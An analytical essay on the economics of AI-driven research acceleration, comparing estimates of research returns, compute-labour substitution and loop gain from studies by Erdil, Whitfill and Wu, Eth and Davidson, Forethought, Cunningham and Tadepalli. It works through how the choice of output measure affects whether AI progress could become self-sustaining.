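Under steady growth, r, the ratio of λ to β, equals the growth rate of output divided by that of research input, so average growth rates determine r but not λ or β separately. In computer vision, efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year and the number of authors by 0.64, which gives an r of about 1.44. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.35 fits these averages as well as a λ of 1.5 with a β of 1.04.

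Erdil and colleagues' estimates for computer vision are much more precise for r than for λ or β. The 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.1 for β, so each upper end is about 20 times the lower. For r, the upper end is only three times the lower. All three intervals also depend on the paper's prior assumptions, because the output data consist of a single average growth rate.

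Longer records don't help much if output and input rise together. Erdil and colleagues examined 67 years of US data in which productivity and research have a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and β separately, those data are equivalent to only about three independent observations. The best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so we can't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity.

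The chess data are better for estimating λ and β because the number of tests fluctuated while efficiency rose. With about 255 observations, the standard errors are 0.08 for λ and 0.07 for β. But developers may have run more tests when they had promising ideas, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing would be due to the ideas. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

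Because λ doesn't change when an analyst raises the output to a power, it is easier to compare across studies than β or r. Across their two computer vision tasks, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 1% more compute went with a 0.145% larger gain, and 1% more human capital with a 0.278% larger gain. If research input combines the two with constant returns to scale, so that doubling both doubles it, λ is the sum of these elasticities, or about 0.42. This is close to the 0.39 for chess, although the vision study measured output as the odds of a correct answer and the chess study measured it as computing efficiency.

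The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two studies used very different inputs. The chess study counted tests, while the vision study used each model's training compute and its authors' track records. Forethought assumes a higher λ of 0.6.

λ does change if the analyst changes the output in a way that isn't a power. Suppose the baseline accuracy on a benchmark is 80%, one new model reaches 85%, and another with ten times the compute reaches 88%. The gain in log-odds is 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.61 for the larger one, which implies an elasticity of 0.24 with respect to compute. If the analyst uses the percentage rise in accuracy instead, the elasticity is 0.20.

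The gap between the log-odds and accuracy elasticities grows as scores approach 100%. With a baseline of 95% and new scores of 97% and 98.5%, the elasticity is 0.37 for log-odds and 0.24 for accuracy. Accuracy makes extra compute look less productive because the better model has less room left to improve.

### How easily can labour replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly a lab shifts between inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab will use about 20% more compute per researcher. Labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute when σ is above one, but extra labour is of little use without extra compute when σ is near zero.

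Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* without measuring research output at all. They assumed that a lab wants a certain amount of research input and chooses the cheapest combination of compute and people to get it. In their model, the cheapest combination satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of people, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The equation no longer includes the amount of research input or how that input becomes output, so an analyst would get the same σ from these data whether they measured output as loss, benchmark scores or algorithmic efficiency.

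The data consist of 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using total research compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). But the experiments that labs need to run get larger as frontier models do, so they also estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, and got −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

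The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as its relative price fell, which suggests that they were substituting it for labour. If they spent a growing share on experiments even as these became relatively more expensive, labour must have been a poor substitute for experiments.

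Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments that research compute could support. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression for frontier experiments, which helps explain why the fit looks so good. The estimate for total compute is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and one alternative method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89.

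Output could still affect the estimate of σ indirectly. If better algorithms make each unit of research compute more productive but leave researchers' productivity unchanged, the equation needs an extra term, (σ − 1) × ln A. Leaving it out pushes the estimate away from one. For example, if A had grown at the same rate as the ratio of wages to compute prices, an estimate of 2.58 would imply a true σ of about 1.8. The extra term disappears for frontier experiments, because better algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion.

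The choice of output can also help determine which kind of compute to count. If the aim is to improve the largest models, the number of near-frontier experiments is probably the better measure. If the aim is to reduce the compute needed for a fixed, modest level of performance, total compute is more appropriate because researchers can run useful experiments at a small scale.

Besiroglu and colleagues instead estimated σ from measured output. They added a term to their equation for benchmark gains, the squared difference between the logarithms of human capital and compute. This term shows whether an unbalanced mix of inputs produces smaller gains than a balanced one, as it would if labour and compute were poor substitutes. Their estimates of σ cluster tightly around one.

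In this kind of study, the choice of output can change the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ. Raising the odds to a power would only add a constant to the logarithm of every gain, so σ would stay the same. But switching from log-odds to accuracy would shrink the gains most for the best models, which tend to use the most compute. The squared term could pick up part of that change, and the analyst would then mistake a property of the scale for a limit on substitution.

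The equation is also an approximation that is most accurate when σ is close to one, so it is poorly suited to testing values such as 2.58 or zero. It compares the training compute of individual models with the skills of their authors, while Whitfill and Wu compared the research compute of whole companies with their staff. The different values of σ therefore don't necessarily conflict.

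## Does research output feed back in the units in which it is measured?

Changing the unit of output can move r from below one to above it, but it can't change whether AI progress would accelerate. Whether it would depends on how much research effort each gain in output adds once AI systems do the research. Most published estimates of r measure output as training efficiency, which adds research effort only when a lab uses it to run more AI systems or to build better ones.

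### Three roles for one symbol

In the simplest model of self-sustaining acceleration, where R = cA, the symbol A has three roles:

- Training saving: the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed to train a model of a given performance. Researchers usually measure this.
- Past progress: the stock of discoveries already made, which makes further ones harder through the term A^(−β).
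- Labour multiplier: the factor by which better methods increase the AI research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply.

Fitting the Jones law relates the training saving to past progress, so if the difficulty of new ideas rises with some power of the training saving, the estimated β accounts for that power. But the same data provide almost no evidence about the labour multiplier, because people did nearly all of the research in the years the data cover.

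Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that past growth rates predict an explosion only "once algorithm quality itself multiplies effective research inputs". If the labour multiplier is A^m, the loop gain is m × r, so an r above one guarantees acceleration only if m is at least one.

A toy model in Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows why. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in 1.5 months. If the one after that takes 4.5 papers, the four systems then running finish it in a little over 1.1 months. If each doubling continues to take 50% more papers than the last, it takes three quarters of the time, and infinitely many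 doublings would take eight months in total.

In this model, efficiency means the cost of running a system, so m is one by construction. Suppose instead that the papers improve training efficiency, and that each doubling lets the lab run only 41% more systems, which makes m 0.5. The doublings need the same 2, 3 and 4.5 papers as before, but they now take 2, 2.1 and 2.25 months. Progress slows, but an analyst who recorded papers and training efficiency would calculate the same r of about 1.7 in both cases.

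Eth and Davidson acknowledge this gap. They warn that an r above one for training efficiency is not straightforwardly a condition for acceleration, but they still treat it as a rough indicator that acceleration is likely. Their reasons are that training and running efficiency improved at similar rates in image recognition, and that a lab can use the compute it saves on training to build a more capable model, which may help research more than extra copies of the old one.

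Forethought roughly estimates that if the lab keeps capability fixed and runs more copies, a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run each copy by a factor of two to four, so m is between 0.5 and 1. The lower figure follows from the finding that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. A fourfold saving can then mean a model half the size trained on half the text, and the compute needed to produce each token depends mainly on model size. If the lab builds a better model instead, Forethought's central estimate of m is 2.

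With an r of 1.4, Forethought's starting estimate from computer vision, these values of m give loop gains from 0.7 to 2.8. Whether progress accelerates can therefore depend on how a lab uses the saving. A lab that wanted faster research would presumably choose the use with the higher gain, but there is little evidence for an m of 2.

### The loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues divide m into two elasticities because researchers measure them in different ways. One, written e_C here, is the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. The other, e_R, is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability.

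Multiplying the two gives m, so the condition for acceleration becomes

r × e_R × e_C > 1

The left side is the loop gain, which equals the return to research times research effort per unit of capability times capability per unit of efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues note that e_C depends on how one defines capability, but the product e_R × e_C does not. Suppose an analyst replaces a capability measure with its square. A 1% rise in efficiency now raises measured capability by twice as large a percentage as before, so e_C doubles. But each 1% rise in measured capability represents half as much real improvement, so e_R halves and the product stays the same.

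This also works for changes of unit that aren't powers. By the chain rule, e_R × e_C is always the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in efficiency, whatever scale the analyst uses for capability in between. With the raw Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its exponential or its logarithm, the two elasticities might vary along the scale, but their product at any given point would be the same.

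The cancellation fails if the two elasticities use different scales. Suppose a study found that doubling the time horizon of a lab's models raises its research effort by 30%, which makes e_R about 0.38. The matching e_C is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to effective compute, about 0.45, so the product is 0.17. An analyst who instead used the ECI's slope of 6.5 for e_C would get a product of 2.5. With r equal to one, this error would put the loop gain far above the threshold when the correct value is far below it.

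The error is harder to spot when two scales have similar names. The slope of 6.5 is for Epoch AI's index, so combining it with productivity gains per point on Anthropic's version of the index could give the wrong answer. Published returns can also be in different units. Forethought's r of 1.2 already includes the conversion from training efficiency to AI labour, so multiplying it by an m of 2 would count the benefit of smarter AI twice.

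### How much must one capability point add to research?

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to make a rough calculation of the loop gain. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also take staff and experimental compute to grow about threefold, so research effort triples as well, and

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

If capability is defined as e raised to the power of the ECI, e_C is 6.5, and the loop gain is above one if e_R is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One ECI point is one log unit of capability, so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

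To see whether recent models have had that much effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

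ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% a point. The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, which is well below one.

They think that fourfold is very likely too high. The figure is a self-assessment of how much more work people get done with AI. Research also depends on compute for experiments, so research effort should rise by less than people's productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold rise in its productivity increases effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per point, which gives a loop gain of 0.19.

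The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gain to Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines one model's effect on productivity with another model's score.

### A different output estimate can reverse the verdict

The threshold of 0.15 depends on the estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole stack, which includes post-training, and one of 1.5 times a year for pretraining at small scale. The table repeats their calculation with each of these figures, holding growth in research effort at threefold and the slope at 6.5. The results for efficiency growth other than threefold, and for a twofold productivity gain, are illustrative arithmetic and not theirs.

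| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Research effort needed per ECI point | Loop gain with a fourfold productivity gain | Loop gain with a twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3× | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.10 | 0.07 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 0.07, and the fourfold productivity gain is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A twofold gain gives about 0.04 per point, which is too little at any of these growth rates. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, though not all of them do AI research.

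The tenfold row is less favourable to acceleration than it looks. The tenfold figure includes gains from post-training and better data, so research effort should include the work that produced them. If this broader effort also grew tenfold a year, r would return to one and the threshold to 0.15. Labs don't publish this spending, so we don't know how fast it grows.

The slope is the other uncertain number. Cunningham and colleagues call it the best measured part of the calculation, but it is estimated from training compute, and scale-dependent innovations make it a less reliable guide to the effect of better algorithms. If, once training runs stop growing, efficiency gains raised capability only half as much as extra compute does, e_C would be 3.25. The threshold in the tenfold row would then return to about 0.15, and the fourfold productivity gain would no longer be enough.

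### Recent gains may be worth more than the average

Spreading the productivity gain evenly over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled research effort and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 0.087 a point, but the last four would each have added 0.17, which is above the threshold of 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average below the threshold is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop gain has been below one for most of the period, but weaker evidence that it is below one now.

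A loop gain below one can still make progress considerably faster. Suppose that growth in staff and compute raises research effort at a rate g_X, and that AI adds to effort in proportion to A^m. Under steady growth,

g_A = r × g_X / (1 − loop gain)

With a loop gain of 0.56, progress is 2.3 times as fast as staff and compute alone would make it. Raising the loop gain from zero to 0.5 would eventually double the speed of progress. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 is therefore compatible with a loop gain below one. If staff and compute stopped growing, progress would slow down.

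Research effort has also become harder to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their estimate of research effort because AI inference probably still accounts for a small share of spending. Once inference takes a large share, research effort will grow much faster than threefold. An r calculated from old input data and new output data would then be too high, because it would attribute gains from extra AI labour to a higher return.

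### A cross-check from spending on AI labour

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate e_R, which doesn't rely on surveys. A lab can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by using a more capable one. They write AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is inference compute, C is capability and γ measures how well capability replaces copies. If the lab spends efficiently,

e_R = γ × S_K

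where S_K is the share of research spending that goes to inference.

An older study of how developers trade training compute for inference compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3, with capability again defined as the exponential of the ECI. Multiplying γ by the slope of 6.5 gives 1 to 2, so each doubling of training efficiency is worth one to two doublings in the number of copies. Forethought's central value of 2 is at the top of this range.

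If r is one and γ is 0.3, the loop gain reaches one when inference takes up about half of research spending. If γ is 0.15, the loop gain stays just below one even if a lab spends its entire research budget on inference. If r is 2.1, as in the tenfold row, the required share falls to about a quarter for the higher γ and about half for the lower. These shares are again illustrative, and no lab has published its actual share. But they suggest that a lab that still spends most of its research budget on people and experiments is unlikely to have reached self-sustaining acceleration.

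### Measuring software by its effect on research

Eth and Davidson build the conversion into the output variable, so they don't need a separate one. Like Forethought, they measure a software improvement by the number of extra AI systems that would help research as much. The labour multiplier then rises one for one with measured output by definition, so an r above one is the condition for acceleration, as long as research needs only labour.

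The difficulty is then measurement, because nobody has observed software in these units. Eth and Davidson admit that the unit is unclear before AI can fully automate research. Forethought therefore has to build its growth rate from other figures. It starts from training efficiency, which doubles every eight or nine months. It shortens the doubling time to six months to include post-training, and then to three to include the benefit of smarter AI. These adjustments almost triple the growth rate of output, mostly because of judgements about what the improvements are worth.

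To test how much depends on smarter AI, Forethought also makes an estimate that counts only the cost of running a model. It starts from the same r of 1.4 and lowers it to about 1, because a training gain produces a smaller gain in running efficiency. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that directly affect running costs, such as distillation, removing parameters from a trained model and storing its numbers less precisely. This version doesn't require deciding how many ordinary researchers equal one better researcher. However, it leaves out Forethought's later reductions for fixed compute and for approaching the limits of software, so it isn't directly comparable to the final estimate of 1.2.

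The reduction for fixed compute is particularly important. Forethought models research input as

R = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

AI labour grows with software, but experimental compute doesn't, so each doubling of software raises research input by only about 41%. If experimental compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers in the historical data, holding it fixed would halve the return, from 4 to 2. Forethought lowers it only to 3, reasoning that the most useful experiments use nearly as much compute as training a leading model. Those training runs have grown too, so labs may not have been able to run many more such experiments.

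With the full reduction to 2, and the other adjustments in proportion, Forethought's final r would be 0.8 instead of 1.2. Whether r exceeds 1 therefore depends on how much growth in experimental compute contributed to past progress.

Eth and Davidson make a larger cut for constant hardware, from a range of roughly 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2. They also explain why compute might not be a severe bottleneck. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a lab could run more experiments on the same chips. Experimenters can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. But as models improve, useful experiments may need to be larger, which would offset some or all of this saving. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance of acceleration if AI fully automates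 research and hardware stays constant.

Shortening training runs uses up another part of the output. If a lab has to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods, it must shorten its training runs as progress speeds up. In Eth and Davidson's example, a lab with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency uses a factor of three to finish training sooner and the remaining factor of ten to build a larger system. A study of training compute would record the full 30-fold gain, although only a tenfold gain contributes to the next system's ability. With this effect included, Forethought estimates that the pace of progress would double after about six doublings of software instead of five, and its overall results hardly change.

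### Two margins of progress

The loop gain treats capability as one number, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI system can always replace a stronger one. Tadepalli objects with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli replaces the single number with two margins, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Better technology raises both. But research needs every task, and extra work on one can't fully make up for a shortage on another.

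If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, people become the bottleneck. Running more copies of the AI brings a lab closer to the limit on its research capacity, but that limit rises only if the AI can do a wider range of tasks. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, unlimited AI labour could raise research capacity to about six times what people achieve alone if AI can do half of all research tasks, and to about 370 times if it can do 90%.

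If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same chips have to cover more tasks. A lab with AI labour equal to three times its human staff can't achieve more than four times what the staff could alone, however many tasks AI can do. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they let a fixed stock of compute support more AI researchers.

Acceleration therefore requires both of these ratios to be above one:

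efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

A 1% rise in the technology level raises efficiency by η percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold. The efficiency return is closer to the labour multiplier than a return based only on training efficiency would be, because half of its weight is on the compute needed to run models.

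Tadepalli then simulated the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| Result | Share of simulated draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one | 49% |
| Only the capability return above one | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

The median of the smaller return is 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 2.21. Efficiency has the smaller return in 80% of the draws, and its growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

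The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The finding that efficiency is usually the limiting margin is more robust, since it depends only on which return is smaller. Errors in the growth of research input can't change it, because they raise or lower both returns by the same factor.

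### What the two-margin model leaves out

Tadepalli's model uses all of its compute to run AI researchers and none for experiments. Tadepalli describes it as a theory of AI labour, not a full account of compute in research. A rough calculation of how much this omission could matter uses the broader measure of research input that lowers the efficiency return to 0.80. That measure gives experimental compute a weight of two thirds and labour one third.

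Once the stock of chips stops growing, the loop gain depends on whether better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If it does, in proportion to the efficiency gain, both inputs grow with efficiency and the loop gain is 0.80. If it doesn't, only labour grows with efficiency, and because labour has a weight of one-third, the loop gain is about 0.27. In this illustration, the central estimate is below one in both cases, although the uncertainty in efficiency growth could put the higher figure above one.

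The model could also understate the feedback. It counts doing an existing task better as efficiency, so research judgement far beyond that of the best human researchers has the same effect as more efficient work of ordinary quality. Tadepalli notes that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is important in some other forecasts. In the model, there are always some tasks that only people can do, so it can't describe what happens after full automation.

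The rule that the slower margin decides seems to conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' appendix on inference efficiency. There, more capable AI improves the methods for running models, which provides more AI labour to speed up research on training. This loop adds to the main loop, so the total can exceed one even when the main loop alone would not.

The two results concern different periods. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress is accelerating at a given moment, taking the current elasticities as given. In Tadepalli's model, both margins can also contribute at a given moment, but the slower one gains weight as AI advances and eventually determines the outcome. Progress can therefore accelerate temporarily even if the long-run condition fails.

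Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the extra loop is currently strong. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains largely levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. If more AI labour adds so little, making it cheaper won't speed up research much. But the speedrun is a small, heavily optimised problem, and agents might find more to improve in a frontier lab's methods.

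### Can narrow ability accelerate alone?

The loop gain includes only the abilities that help AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these abilities narrow capability, and those that raise economic output broad capability. AI systems might become much better at optimising training code, for example, without improving as fast at work whose results are hard to check. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while broad capability didn't.

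Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how its response to efficiency changes. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.2% for each 1% rise in efficiency. If the response of broad capability to efficiency falls by 0.3% over the same 1% rise, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.1%, so progress on most other work slows even as algorithms improve faster.

An index made mostly of programming and mathematics problems could therefore show an acceleration that revenue or wider economic data didn't. Conversely, revenue could accelerate without any strengthening of the research loop if new models earned more mainly because they were better at office work.

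Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause this kind of split. Ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while other practical skills need data that developers don't have. But the split may not last, because a system built to optimise benchmarks could discover a method that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with many other kinds of work.

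The narrow loop can also die out on its own if AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, so total compute can never fall by more than half. At first, a 1% efficiency gain in that step raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After a tenfold gain, the step uses only a small part of the remaining compute, and a further 1% gain raises overall efficiency by 0.09%. A loop gain that started at 1.5 would have fallen to 0.27, even if AI systems were still as good at research as before.

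Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making inference faster, and less with new network designs. Measured efficiency in the improved step alone could keep accelerating after overall training efficiency had stalled. An r fitted during the spurt would also overstate the return once the easier step had little room left for improvement.

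Broad capability matters more when compute can grow, because it can bring in the money to buy chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological ones. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This isn't self-sustaining acceleration as defined here, because higher economic output pays for more research inputs. A purely narrow acceleration would do less to start the economic loop, since better training algorithms raise output in other sectors only if they also improve the abilities that customers pay for.
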